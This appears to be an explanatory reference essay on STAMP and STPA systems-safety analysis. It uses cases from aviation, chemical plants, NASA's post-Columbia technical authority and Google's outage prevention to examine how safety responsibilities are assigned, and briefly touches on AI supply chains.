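# STAMP and STPA: assigning safety responsibilities in AI systems

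## How STAMP and STPA work, and what they mean by a responsibility

STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published it in 2004. In this theory, accidents come from inadequate control, meaning that someone or something should have kept a system within safe limits but didn't. Two methods apply the theory. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for accidents that could happen, ideally while engineers are still designing the system. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) analyses an accident that has already happened. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that the aviation, defence and car industries use STPA widely, and that the process industry (chemical plants, refineries) uses it rather less.

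As part of an STPA, analysts list the responsibilities of each controller in the system, meaning what it has to do to keep the system safe. A controller can be a pilot, a ministry or a circuit board. How fully the list establishes who is responsible for safety depends on where its entries come from and what "responsibility" means in STPA.

### Chains of failures, and accidents without any

Safety engineers have long explained accidents as chains of events. In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit somebody. The older kinds of hazard analysis map out such chains and look for ways to break them, such as using a metal that doesn't corrode, adding a second valve in case the first one sticks, or building a wall around the tank. Fault tree analysis, for instance,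 starts from the loss and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson accepted that explaining an accident as a chain of events works for fairly simple systems and for parts that break, but she objected that the investigator chooses the chain. An investigator can always trace a chain back one more event, so where it stops depends on the investigator's purpose. One who wants somebody to blame tends to stop when the chain reaches a person.

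The links between events are also a matter of choice, even when nobody disputes the events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to fly the approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed R into the flight management computer. R was the code for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot typed R after asking for the Rozo approach. For example, the captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot; the approach chart identified Rozo as R while the computer required the full name; the computer didn't show that the first beacon on its list wasn't the nearest; the airline hadn't warned its crews about duplicate codes; and no worldwide standard covered the navigation databases. Each explanation is logically enough to connect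 the two events, but each makes a different party responsible for preventing the next crash.

A deeper problem is that some accidents involve no failures. In engineering, a part fails when it does not meet its requirements, and reliability is the probability that it does meet them. Safety is the absence of accidents, and Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system can have either property without the other. Her standard example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the software should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the software did both. The catalyst had just gone in and the flow of cooling water was only beginning to rise,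 so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve.

The parts were reliable, so more reliable ones would not have helped. Nobody had considered that the instruction "freeze everything" could, at the wrong moment, deprive a hot reactor of water. Software makes this sort of accident more common because programs don't wear out or physically break. *An STPA Primer* (2013) says that software can be perfectly reliable and meet every requirement but still be unsafe if the requirements specify unsafe behaviour.

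The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. That was true of the catalyst scientists originally tested, but its composition had since changed and nobody had retested it. The ethylbenzene reacted, gas built up, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out. The system worked as intended, but it also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that no physical safeguard failed until the vessels gave way.

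The basic unit in STAMP is the safety constraint rather than the event. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay out of danger, such as no catalyst without cooling water. After an accident, the investigator asks which constraint was violated, what should have enforced it, and why it didn't. Leveson and Thomas define control very broadly, counting interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance and company culture as forms of it, and they say that the model leaves out no causes. It is hard to imagine an accident that would refute such a theory. But they also describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, not a method of analysis, and such assumptions are useful if people who start from them notice things that others miss.

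### The control loop

A control loop has a controller and a process it controls. The controller issues control actions, such as commands, instructions and limits, and receives information about what the process is doing, called feedback. It has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm, the rule or habit it uses to choose the next action based on that model. Engineers usually call a human controller's process model a mental model.

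In software, the process model consists of the values of some variables, though Leveson and Thomas speak of beliefs for both people and programs. A wrong value in its software's process model destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a false signal. This was normal for those sensors, but the software's requirements did not include it. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

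A process model can go wrong because the feedback is false, because the controller misreads or ignores accurate feedback, because feedback comes late or not at all, or because the designers never provided any. A search for broken parts will miss the last of these causes, because there is no sensor to break.

Real systems have many control loops at different levels. In STPA, the analyst draws them as a control structure, with authority running down the page and feedback running up. In aviation, air traffic control sits above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above the engines and brakes. Everything in the middle is both a controller of the level below and a controlled process for the level above. Control in this sense does not require obedience. A pilot may refuse an instruction to keep the aircraft safe, but air traffic control is still drawn above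 the crew because it directs pilots and they do not direct it.

An arrow therefore means only that a channel exists or is planned. Leveson's control structure for Moerdijk extends up to the Dutch regulators. The regulators did have a channel to Shell, but at annual inspections they checked whether the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

### The four steps, on a train door

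The first step of STPA is to say what the analysis should prevent. A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a ruined mission or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. STPA separates the two because engineers can't control the surroundings. For example, they can't choose the wind direction on the day of a chemical release, but they can try to stop the release. A hazard should also be a state that the system never needs to be in, so a train moving with an open door is a hazard, but a moving train alone is not.

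Leveson lists six hazards for automatic train doors, including a door that opens while the train is moving, a door that closes on someone in the doorway, and doors that nobody can open for an evacuation between stations. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, the doors must stay closed while the train is moving. Two of her constraints conflict, because the doors must open only at a platform, but in an emergency they must open anywhere the train has stopped. Finding this conflict on paper costs much less than finding it after the doors are built.

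The second step is to draw the control structure. The hazards and constraints here come from Leveson's example, and the rest is invented and deliberately small. A driver presses a button to release the doors. A door controller, a small computer, sends open and close commands to the door motors. It receives the train's speed, its position against the platform, the state of each door, and a signal if something is in the way. The train company is above the driver in the structure, and it writes the operating rules and reads the incident reports.

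In the third step the analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways.

| How the command goes wrong | Example with the "open" command | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The door controller does not give the open command when the train has stopped between stations and passengers must get out | No escape |
| Given | The door controller gives the open command while the train is moving | Door opens in motion |
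| Given too early, too late or out of order | The door controller gives the open command before the train has lined up with the platform | Door opens away from the platform |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The door controller stops the open command while a passenger is in the doorway | Door closes on someone |

The fourth way applies only to commands that last for some time. Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. It includes subtypes for commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction.

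A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts. In "the door controller gives the open command while the train is moving", the source is the door controller, the type is "gives", the control action is the open command, and the context is the moving train. The fifth part is a link to the hazard. The context matters most because the door controller is supposed to open the doors, and doing so is dangerous only in some circumstances. The context must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's beliefs about them. "The door controller gives the open command when it wrongly registers that the train has stopped" is a mistake at this stage because it names one cause, which will make the analysts slow to look for others.

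Each unsafe control action converts directly into a requirement. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for each type: the controller shall provide the command under a given condition, shall not provide it under another condition, shall provide it within a set number of seconds of an event, or shall stop providing it within a set number of seconds of another event.

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain either why a controller would take an unsafe action or why a correct command would not have its effect (the motor jams, the signal gets lost). Suppose the train brakes on a wet rail and its wheels lock and slide. The speed sensor measures wheel rotation and correctly reports zero, so the door controller treats the train as stopped. The driver presses the release a moment early, relying on the controller to hold the doors shut until the train has stopped,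 and the doors open while it is still moving. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem in an aircraft, where the wheel speed may drop to zero for an instant during a skid and the automatic brakes then do nothing, because the computer treats the aircraft as already stopped. They warn against listing isolated causes like "speed sensor failure". In the train scenario the sensor works, and the doors open because the wheels slide, the controller relies on wheel rotation, and the driver presses the release early.

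One remedy for this scenario might be a second measure of speed that doesn't depend on the wheels. Any remedy then needs its own analysis. In an example with a high-voltage cabinet, Leveson considers adding a lamp that lights when the power is on, but notices that a burned-out bulb would make a live cabinet look safe. It is better for the lamp to light when the power is off, so that people take an unlit lamp as a warning.

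Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation STPA had found all the causal scenarios that the traditional analyses found, and many more. In 2026 Leveson is more guarded about comparisons with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, in which a team goes through a plant asking what happens if a flow or a temperature deviates from plan. She says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have weaknesses, often because the STPA teams were beginners. She considers the best to be one involving a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had produced 436 actions before the plant opened but had missed the need for a valve cutoff, whose absence later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire, anticipated its causes. The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant and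 is retold by the method's inventor. It also measures how many causes a team finds, not whether anybody at the plant takes charge of them.

### From a hazard to a list of responsibilities

Analysts assign responsibilities during the second step, after identifying the controllers and before labeling the arrows. Leveson and Thomas treat responsibilities as a refinement of the safety constraints, specifying what each entity must do so that together they enforce the constraint. Their worked example is an airliner's wheel brakes.

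The handbook's example starts from the hazard that an aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects. This can happen if the aircraft doesn't slow down enough after landing. Inverting that condition gives the constraint that, after a landing or an abandoned take-off, the aircraft must begin to decelerate within a certain number of seconds and at no less than a certain rate. No single component can ensure this, so the handbook divides the responsibilities among three holders. A few of these responsibilities also serve related constraints, such as the one on keeping the aircraft straight.

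| Holder | Responsibilities |
| --- | --- |
| Wheel brakes | R-1: slow the wheels on command |
| Brake control unit (a computer) | R-2: apply the brakes when the crew asks; R-3: pulse them in a skid; R-4: brake automatically on landing or an abandoned take-off |
| Flight crew | R-5: decide when to brake; R-6: choose automatic, normal or manual braking; R-7: set up the control unit beforehand; R-8: monitor the braking, and if the unit malfunctions, switch it off and brake by hand |

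The analysts use this list to work out which commands and feedback are needed. To meet R-8, the crew needs a way to switch the unit off, so the designers must provide one. The crew also needs to know when the unit is malfunctioning, so the unit must report its faults. To meet R-3, the unit needs wheel speeds to detect a skid. For anyone interested in duties, the best feature of the procedure is that analysts must ask what each holder of a responsibility needs to carry it out. The handbook's checklist also includes a review of the responsibilities for gaps and conflicts.

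Accidents can happen when responsibilities have gaps or conflict. Leveson describes a friendly-fire accident in which one operator aboard a radar aircraft tracked planes inside a no-fly zone, another tracked planes outside it, and the two were confused about who was responsible for planes near the boundary. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the ground controller and an automatic collision-avoidance system gave the pilots contradictory advice. Leveson and Thomas warn of diffusion of responsibility when two controllers share a process and neither directs the other, since each may assume the other is handling it.

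A designer's responsibilities also depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. The analyst can draw it anywhere, and Leveson writes that designers are then responsible only for the factors they can control. The designers of a chemical plant are responsible for releases from the plant but not for the town's growth toward it, though they owe the local authorities the information needed to plan for an emergency. If the analysis covers the whole region, zoning becomes somebody's responsibility as well. A narrow boundary can therefore leave a responsibility off the list without anyone having decided that nobody should hold it.

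Some of the braking list may seem odd to a lawyer. The holder of R-1 is a set of discs and hydraulic lines. The handbook writes "TBD" for the seconds and the rate in the constraint behind R-1, which is reasonable in a tutorial, but nobody can say whether the brakes complied until those numbers are filled in. R-8 makes the crew responsible for switching off a faulty unit. In one of the handbook's own loss scenarios, the unit develops a fault and reports it, but the crew does nothing. The analysis had given them the responsibility, but the operating procedures never said that a fault report meant switching the unit off.

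CAST uses the same concepts to analyze an accident after it has happened. Investigators draw the control structure as it stood before the accident. To explain the accident rather than assign blame, they ask what each controller's responsibilities were, what it did, what feedback it had, and why its actions made sense at the time. At Moerdijk, the operators turned up the heat in a reactor that was already too hot. Leveson finds that nobody had trained them in starting the plant, that the automatic controls gave them almost no help during a restart, and that their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The alarms seemed normal to them for a start-up. They were following work instructions that operators without the necessary experience had written and no safety engineer had reviewed.

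### Three senses of "responsible"

In ordinary English, being responsible for something can mean having the task of doing it, having to answer for whether it gets done, or deserving blame if it doesn't. One person is often responsible in all three ways, so the meanings are easy to confuse.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. In Leveson's account, closing the doors was the task of the assistant boatswain, who had gone to his cabin for a short break and fallen asleep. The first officer normally stayed on deck to make sure the doors were closed, but that day he went up to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, as first officers commonly did. The captain, who has to answer for the ship no matter who closes its doors, could not see them from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show whether they were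 closed. It is fairly easy to identify who had the task and who had to answer for the ship, but much harder to assign blame, because one can make a case against the man who slept, the officer who left, the company that set the schedule, or whoever designed the wheelhouse without an indicator light.

STPA assigns responsibility in the first sense, the task, and does not assign blame. A set of brakes can therefore have a responsibility, even though it can't be asked to explain a failure. When the controllers are managers and departments, Leveson and Thomas add authority and accountability to the control loop. In Leveson's 2026 version, responsibility attaches to the controller, the control actions assigned to it represent its authority, and feedback implements accountability, "at least partly". A superior can learn what happened from feedback, but accountability also requires that somebody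 can demand an explanation and act if the explanation is bad. An upward arrow on a diagram does not guarantee either.

### A yardstick: the ownable duty

A responsibility on an STPA list may or may not be one that somebody could take on and be held to. The yardstick for telling these apart is this reference's own, and neither Leveson nor Thomas should get the credit or the blame for it. A responsibility is an ownable duty if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

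1. Is the holder a person or a body, such as a team, a company or an agency?
2. Does the holder have the authority to do what the duty requires?
3. Does the holder get the feedback needed to do it?
4. Can someone check whether the holder has complied?
5. Has the holder accepted the duty?

A good STPA does much to address the second and third of these, since it derives the commands and the feedback from the responsibilities. It also helps with checking, because an auditor can test a requirement that specifies a definite context and a number. The method is designed to apply whatever the answer to the first question. When a machine holds the task, a person one level up can still own the duty to ensure that the machine performs it, but the analysis will name that person only if the control structure includes the people who build and maintain the machine. Acceptance lies largely outside the procedure.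 Leveson says that management and the broader workforce should approve the safety goals, which is a start, but a workforce can approve a goal in general without any member agreeing to a particular job.

The answers won't always be a clear yes or no, as the *Herald* shows. The assistant boatswain was a person with the authority to close the doors, he could see them when he was at his post, and he presumably knew the job was his. But the check on his work had gradually lapsed, because the first officer who should have been standing there had got into the habit of leaving. The captain had a duty not to sail with the doors open and full authority to carry it out, but he had no feedback on whether they were closed, which a light in the wheelhouse would have supplied.

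## NASA's technical authority after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had struck a wing during the launch, and NASA managers had turned down the chance to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The board that investigated the accident blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The programmes funded the safety staff who checked them, so a programme manager could in effect decide how much checking to buy. The board wanted a technical authority independent of the programmes, similar to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines. This authority would have "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", where a waiver is permission to fly without meeting a requirement.

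NASA responded with the Independent Technical Authority (ITA), a set of powers that its administrator gave to the chief engineer, who passed parts of them on to individual experts called warrant holders. A system warrant holder covered one large system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and a discipline warrant holder covered a field of engineering across the whole agency. Both relied on trusted agents, engineers around NASA who gathered and analysed data for them. Warrant holders did not report to programme managers or depend on them for money. On matters of human safety, they had the same authority as programme managers, and headquarters settled disagreements between them.

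The warrants were a promising start at creating duties that someone could own, because each belonged to a named person with real authority. In 2005 NASA asked a group at MIT, including Leveson and a doctoral student, Nicolas Dulac, to help plan a review of how well the Independent Technical Authority (ITA) was working. The group applied STPA to the organisation itself.

### Matching requirements to offices

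In Leveson's account, the hazard was poor engineering and management decision-making leading to a loss. This is much vaguer than an open door on a moving train, because people can disagree about whether a decision was poor, so most of the detail had to come from the requirements. The team wrote four general requirements: safety must come first in technical decisions; highly qualified experts must make the safety-related decisions, with broad participation from the workforce; safety analyses must be available from the earliest design work onwards; and staff must have ways to raise technical concerns and get them resolved. The team then refined these into 18 more specific requirements, some based on general principles of safety management and others on the reports into the *Columbia* accident and the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

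Next the team drew the control structure, which ran up to Congress and the White House, and listed each office's safety responsibilities. Finally, it matched each requirement to the offices responsible for it, a step Leveson calls a gap analysis. For example, five offices shared responsibility for the requirement that NASA establish, enforce and maintain state-of-the-art safety standards.

| Holder | Part in maintaining the standards |
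| --- | --- |
| Chief engineer | Develop, monitor and maintain technical standards and policy |
| Discipline warrant holders | Recommend which standards to write or update first; approve those in their own field |
| Trusted agents | Represent the warrant holders on standards committees |
| NASA Technical Standards Program | Coordinate with the warrant holders when writing or updating standards |
| Headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance | Develop general standards for safety, reliability and quality processes, including hazard analysis |

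This requirement was a problem because more than one group was responsible for it. NASA's plan moved some standards to the ITA and left others, including those for spacecraft that carry people, with the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, but it did not clearly divide responsibility between the two. They could have issued conflicting standards, or each could have left a standard for the other to write.

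The plan made no one responsible for some other requirements. One required engineers and managers to learn to use the results of hazard analyses in their decisions, but the plan did not name anyone to train them. Another required a way to complain about the ITA itself. All the channels for raising a technical concern went through the warrant holders, so an engineer with a concern about a warrant holder had no independent way to raise it.

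The most serious gap in the plan concerned hazard analysis. Safety offices at NASA's centres had done much of this work, and the plan moved it to the engineers. Leveson agrees with the move, but she found it hard to tell who would provide the resources, update the analyses as designs changed, keep the hazard logs, and check whether an anomaly in flight pointed to a hazard. Foam damage to the shuttle had shown why that last check matters. Engineers had identified this damage as a hazard when they designed the shuttle, but over the years NASA dropped the process for updating hazard analyses after anomalies in flight. The shuttle standard required a review only when the design was new or had changed, so no one had to reopen the analysis when foam kept falling off.

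People can also be given a duty without the means to carry it out. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) point out in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* that NASA had protected the warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure, but not the trusted agents. Each agent worked for both a project and a warrant holder, and might have to report a problem that would delay their own project. The warrant holders therefore had independent authority but depended on feedback from people who were not independent.

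Someone comparing a list of the requirements with a list of the offices could have noticed, without much theory, that nobody had the job of training the managers. But somebody has to write both lists, and ordinary job descriptions aren't enough. Leveson notes that most organisations have a description for every employee but don't necessarily separate out the safety duties. The result also depends heavily on the list of requirements, because the comparison can't reveal a missing duty that the team never thought to require.

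### Two hundred and fifty risks

The team then asked how each office could fail at the duties it did have. They adapted STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action to organisational decisions. The ITA could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long to decide, or decide correctly but have too little effect on what NASA built and flew.

The system warrant holders had to approve or refuse waivers. They might approve an unsafe waiver, perhaps because of poor information, too little time, or pressure from the programme. They might also approve designs without checking them against the safety requirements, until waivers became routine, or answer so slowly that engineers began to work around them. Giving warrant holders the duty to decide on all waivers is therefore not enough. They also need a standard for refusing a waiver, a deadline for answering, and enough staff to meet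 both.

The chief engineer had to maintain NASA's technical standards. The risks in this role were that NASA would have no standards in some area, write inadequate ones, weaken good ones under outside pressure, or fail to update them as conditions changed.

The full list had about 250 risks. NASA had meanwhile done its own analysis, in which risk experts interviewed staff and held meetings, and had identified about 100. According to Leveson, the MIT team's list included all of NASA's risks, though the team did not know NASA's results when it compiled the list.

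The comparison is less impressive than it first appears. NASA only wanted to decide what its coming review should cover, and the MIT team included more bodies, such as Congress, in its analysis. Leveson acknowledges that NASA's experts may have considered and discarded some of the other risks. She also says that many of the 250 were closely related, because people with related duties could fail in related ways.

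Nobody could review 250 risks at once, so the team sorted them into three groups: immediate concerns for the coming review, longer-term concerns for later reviews, and concerns that ordinary processes such as inspections could handle. One immediate concern was whether people at NASA supported the ITA. The team thought the ITA would not last without that support, which resembles acceptance, the last test of an ownable duty. A longer-term concern was whether NASA could find good successors to the first warrant holders, which nobody could judge in the ITA's first year.

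### Simulating an authority that loses its authority

A list of duties describes an organisation at one moment, but people may carry out their duties at first and then gradually stop. The team therefore also built a computer simulation using system dynamics, a way of modelling quantities that feed back on one another over time. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) explains the method with an example of news spreading among 100 people. The rate at which people learn the news is the number who know it times the number who don't, divided by 100. When one person knows the news, the rate is 0.99 people per unit of time; when 50 know, it is 25; when 99 know, it is 0.99 again. The same rule therefore makes the news spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

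The NASA model had nine linked parts, including the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the number and skill of the safety staff, how successful the programme seemed to managers, and the ITA. The team ran it 200 times, randomly varying the ITA settings by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the ITA kept risk low for a long time, but its effectiveness slowly declined because success made managers complacent and they moved resources elsewhere. In the other runs, the ITA's effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. Accidents followed and NASA put more money into safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to make much difference, and the overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

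The 75% figure depends on the starting values and range of variation the team chose, so it is not a forecast that the ITA would probably succeed. The model was more useful for deciding what to monitor. In the simulation, the accumulation of waivers became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast, while the number of problems under investigation gave an earlier signal. Investigators can work faster for a while, but eventually they cut corners, the fixes get worse and the backlog grows. Dulac and colleagues also suggested tracking who applied to become a warrant holder, since the best engineers would stop applying if the job lost its prestige. They cautioned that these indicators still needed testing on the real organisation.

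### What became of the authority

The team based its analysis on NASA's plan of March 2005 and delivered its findings to the chief engineer that June. It is unclear how many of the team's recommendations NASA adopted, and the plan did not last. NASA was changing so fast that Dulac and colleagues warned in their 2007 report that the ITA models needed updating.

In 2006 NASA, under its new administrator Michael Griffin, began to phase out the warrant holders. Technical authority moved to the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres and to the chief engineers of individual projects. A new group of senior experts, the technical fellows, would advise and look after standards but not exercise technical authority.

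Griffin set out the new division of duties in an email to NASA executives in April 2006. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety and mission assurance staff would certify that the manager had complied. These duties are easier to check than "put safety first", because each requires somebody to make a statement that they may later have to defend. Within weeks Griffin had to write again, because some managers outside the programmes believed that they owned all the requirements, including those for what a mission should achieve. He wrote that they could argue their case, but the programme side would decide unless his own office overruled it, which would be "a big deal".

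A drawback of the change was that an organisation now owned a requirement, whereas under the ITA an engineer could name the person who owned it. An organisation can hold a duty, but outsiders may have trouble finding out who in it is doing the work.

For the 2007 study, the MIT team interviewed 44 NASA employees while the agency was reorganising. The team asked most of them who should hold each of 16 safety responsibilities, including deciding what counts as an anomaly, getting the results of hazard analyses into designs, and approving departures from technical requirements. The 29 who answered disagreed to some extent about all 16. Their answers don't prove that people were neglecting these duties, because the question was only about who should hold them. But several of the duties were similar to those for which the gap analysis had found no clear holder.

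NASA kept the principle of independence. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version with three authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine, and traces it to the *Columbia* board's recommendation. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes programmes and technical authorities as organisationally and financially separate. In February 2017, fourteen years after the accident, a NASA team began reviewing whether the agency was meeting the intent of the board's report, according to NASA (2018).

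### Where the chain of command ends

Every office inside NASA ultimately answers to the administrator. When the MIT team found that nobody had the job of training managers, the administrator could assign it to an office and fund it. Often nobody has that authority over an AI product. One company may train the model, another may build software on it, and a hospital or a bank may use the software. An analyst can compare requirements with responsibilities across all three and find the same kind of gap, but none of the three can order another to fill it. They have to agree on a contract, or a government has to impose the duty. NASA's experience is therefore a better guide to assigning duties within a single AI company than across several organizations.

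NASA has had trouble where it depends on contractors. In the MIT team's simulation, contracting out more work made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate that work, after which risk rose steeply. NASA's safety panel reported a real problem of this kind in 2025, after examining fixed-price contracts for developing crewed spacecraft, including Boeing's Starliner and SpaceX's Dragon. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel concluded that NASA's early use of such contracts had blurred the responsibilities of NASA and the companies and weakened NASA's technical oversight.

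Drug safety is probably closer to an AI supply chain, because it involves separate organisations with different interests. Leveson describes a gap analysis by her student Matthieu Couturier of the system that should have protected patients from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after trials linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Couturier found no obvious gaps, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug companies and the doctors were all responsible for watching for harmful effects. But Vioxx had brought Merck $2.5 billion in 2003, about a ninth of its revenue, and Leveson doubts that a company in that position can police its own drug without strong outside oversight. Doctors needed information that did not come from Merck's sales representatives. The FDA had recommended an animal study of the drug's effects on the heart in 2000, but nobody did it. In 2007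 Congress gave the FDA more responsibilities and new authority.

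## Google's quota system and the spread of STPA among its engineers

Google is more like NASA than the drug industry, because one company runs the whole system and somebody in it can order others to close a gap. The people who use STPA there are mostly site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services such as Google Maps running. They have long worked with error budgets, which let a team release changes as fast as it likes until its service has used up an agreed amount of failure. Error budgets work for slow web pages but not for leaks of private data, because the acceptable number of leaks is zero.

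Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, give this as one reason for Google's interest in STAMP. Another reason is that engineers' usual diagrams, which show data moving between programs, can have more than 100 boxes and don't show which program controls which. Their main example is an outage in 2021.

### An outage with several weeks' notice

Google sets quotas, or limits on computing resources, for some of its internal services. To save resources, a program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its limit.

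In STPA's terms, the rightsizer is a controller and reducing a quota is its control action. As feedback, it receives a figure for a service's current use from the quota service. Calculating that figure involves several data collectors and some complicated code. The unsafe control action is reducing a service's quota below what the service needs, so the safety requirement is that the rightsizer must not do this.

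The engineers then looked for loss scenarios in four places. The rightsizer could make a bad decision from correct figures. It could receive wrong figures, or none. Its instruction could fail to reach the quota system, or could arrive and be handled badly. Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the rule for adjusting quotas but understood the usage figures less well. If a figure was too low, the rightsizer would shrink the quota to match, exactly as designed.

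In the 2021 incident, the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks before a new quota took effect so that someone could intervene if it was wrong, but nobody was told that a cut was pending. The cut took effect after the delay, and a significant outage followed.

Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same outage, with a delay of 30 days. In his version, indicators showed that the cut was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them. This difference affects which duty to assign. Someone has to build a warning if none exists, but if one exists and nobody reads it, someone needs the job of reading it, which is easier to arrange but also easier to let lapse.

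The mechanism also closely matches that of a public outage in December 2020, which took down Gmail and YouTube (Bergen and Grant, 2020, *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*). Google had moved its User ID Service to a new quota system that October but left parts of the old one in place, and these wrongly reported the service's usage as zero, according to a company statement in SecurityWeek. A grace period delayed the resulting quota cut, then ran out. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a reported load of zero for a single service, according to a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020). Falzone and Treynor Sloss date their incident to 2021 and don't connect it to the outage, so the incidents may be separate.

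Their account implies at least three duties, although they write out only the one about the size of the cut as a requirement.

| What has to hold | Who or what would have to ensure it |
| --- | --- |
| The rightsizer never cuts a quota below what the service currently needs | The rightsizer, which is a program |
| The usage figure matches what the service really uses | The data collectors and the code that combines their results; no team named |
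| Someone who can stop a bad cut hears about it in time | Nobody named |

Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the improvements lay in other parts of the system, including some that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer, but they don't identify the teams that had to make them. An engineer inside Google could presumably look this up, but as published, none of the three is a duty that a specific team could own. The warning is the most instructive of the three because Google had a safeguard that depended on "someone" stepping in, and there was no such person.

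It's also unclear whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. Anyone who knows that a bad usage figure caused an outage will look at usage figures sooner, so the case shows that STPA's questions lead engineers to the usage figures, but not that they would have done so in time to prevent the outage.

### The pilot and its four incidents

Google first used STPA in 2020. The following year, Tim Falzone, a Google engineer, and John Thomas of MIT described a pilot study in *STPA at Google*. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports the pilot's main result: two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

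That's a remarkable result for less than one engineer-year of work, but the four incidents are the pilot authors' own estimate of what would have happened, and one of those authors teaches the method. To prevent an incident, the analysts have to find the flaw without knowing what it will cause, a team has to agree that it is worth fixing, and the fix has to arrive before the outage. A pilot that finds defects is evidence for only the first step. Still, the pilot would probably have paid for itself even if the estimate is four times too high, given what a major outage costs a company of Google's size.

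### A closed road that the map shows as open

A later analysis gives better evidence, because outsiders can check the reasoning. Google Maps gets lists of closed roads from a third party. Engineers had designed a program to compare each new list with the previous one and send only the changes to the map. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that the design looked about as simple as software gets and that everyone had approved it. He asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on it.

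The slides *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) start with a loss, such as sending drivers into a parade, and work through one way a closure could be missing from the map. The first list of closures contains I-95 and 14th Street. The next list adds 25th Street, so the program sends the map a request to close it, but the request fails. The list after that also includes 25th Street. The program compares the two latest lists, finds 25th Street on both, and sends nothing. The map therefore still shows the closed street as open, and the program never retries the request.

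The program's process model assumed that the previous list matched the map. The program received no feedback from the map, so nothing could correct this assumption if it was wrong. A natural fix is to compare the new list with what is on the map.

The developers found three flaws in that first session and asked for another. In all, five engineers spent about 27 hours finding and fixing seven flaws. Nobody had built the system yet, so they only had to rewrite the design document.

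This is the clearest case at Google of findings that led to completed changes. The developers who had to make the changes were in the room when the analysis found the problems. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, say that the analysis prevented a major outage for every user in a region, and that without STPA the flaws would have taken up weeks or months "in testing or post-launch". Ordinary testing might therefore have caught some of them before they affected any drivers.

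### A fifth of an analysis

Klein says his colleagues usually do about 20% of an STPA. They rarely have time for the rest, mostly because they have already found so much. In the road case, they looked at about a fifth of the control structure.

Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, defends this as an adaptation to commercial software. He calls the MIT approach absolutist. The designers of a nuclear plant have to deal with every scenario, he says, but a software company can't afford to. Klein's team therefore ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and, more importantly, by how much it would cost to prevent. They avoid ranking by probability because they seldom have enough data to estimate it.

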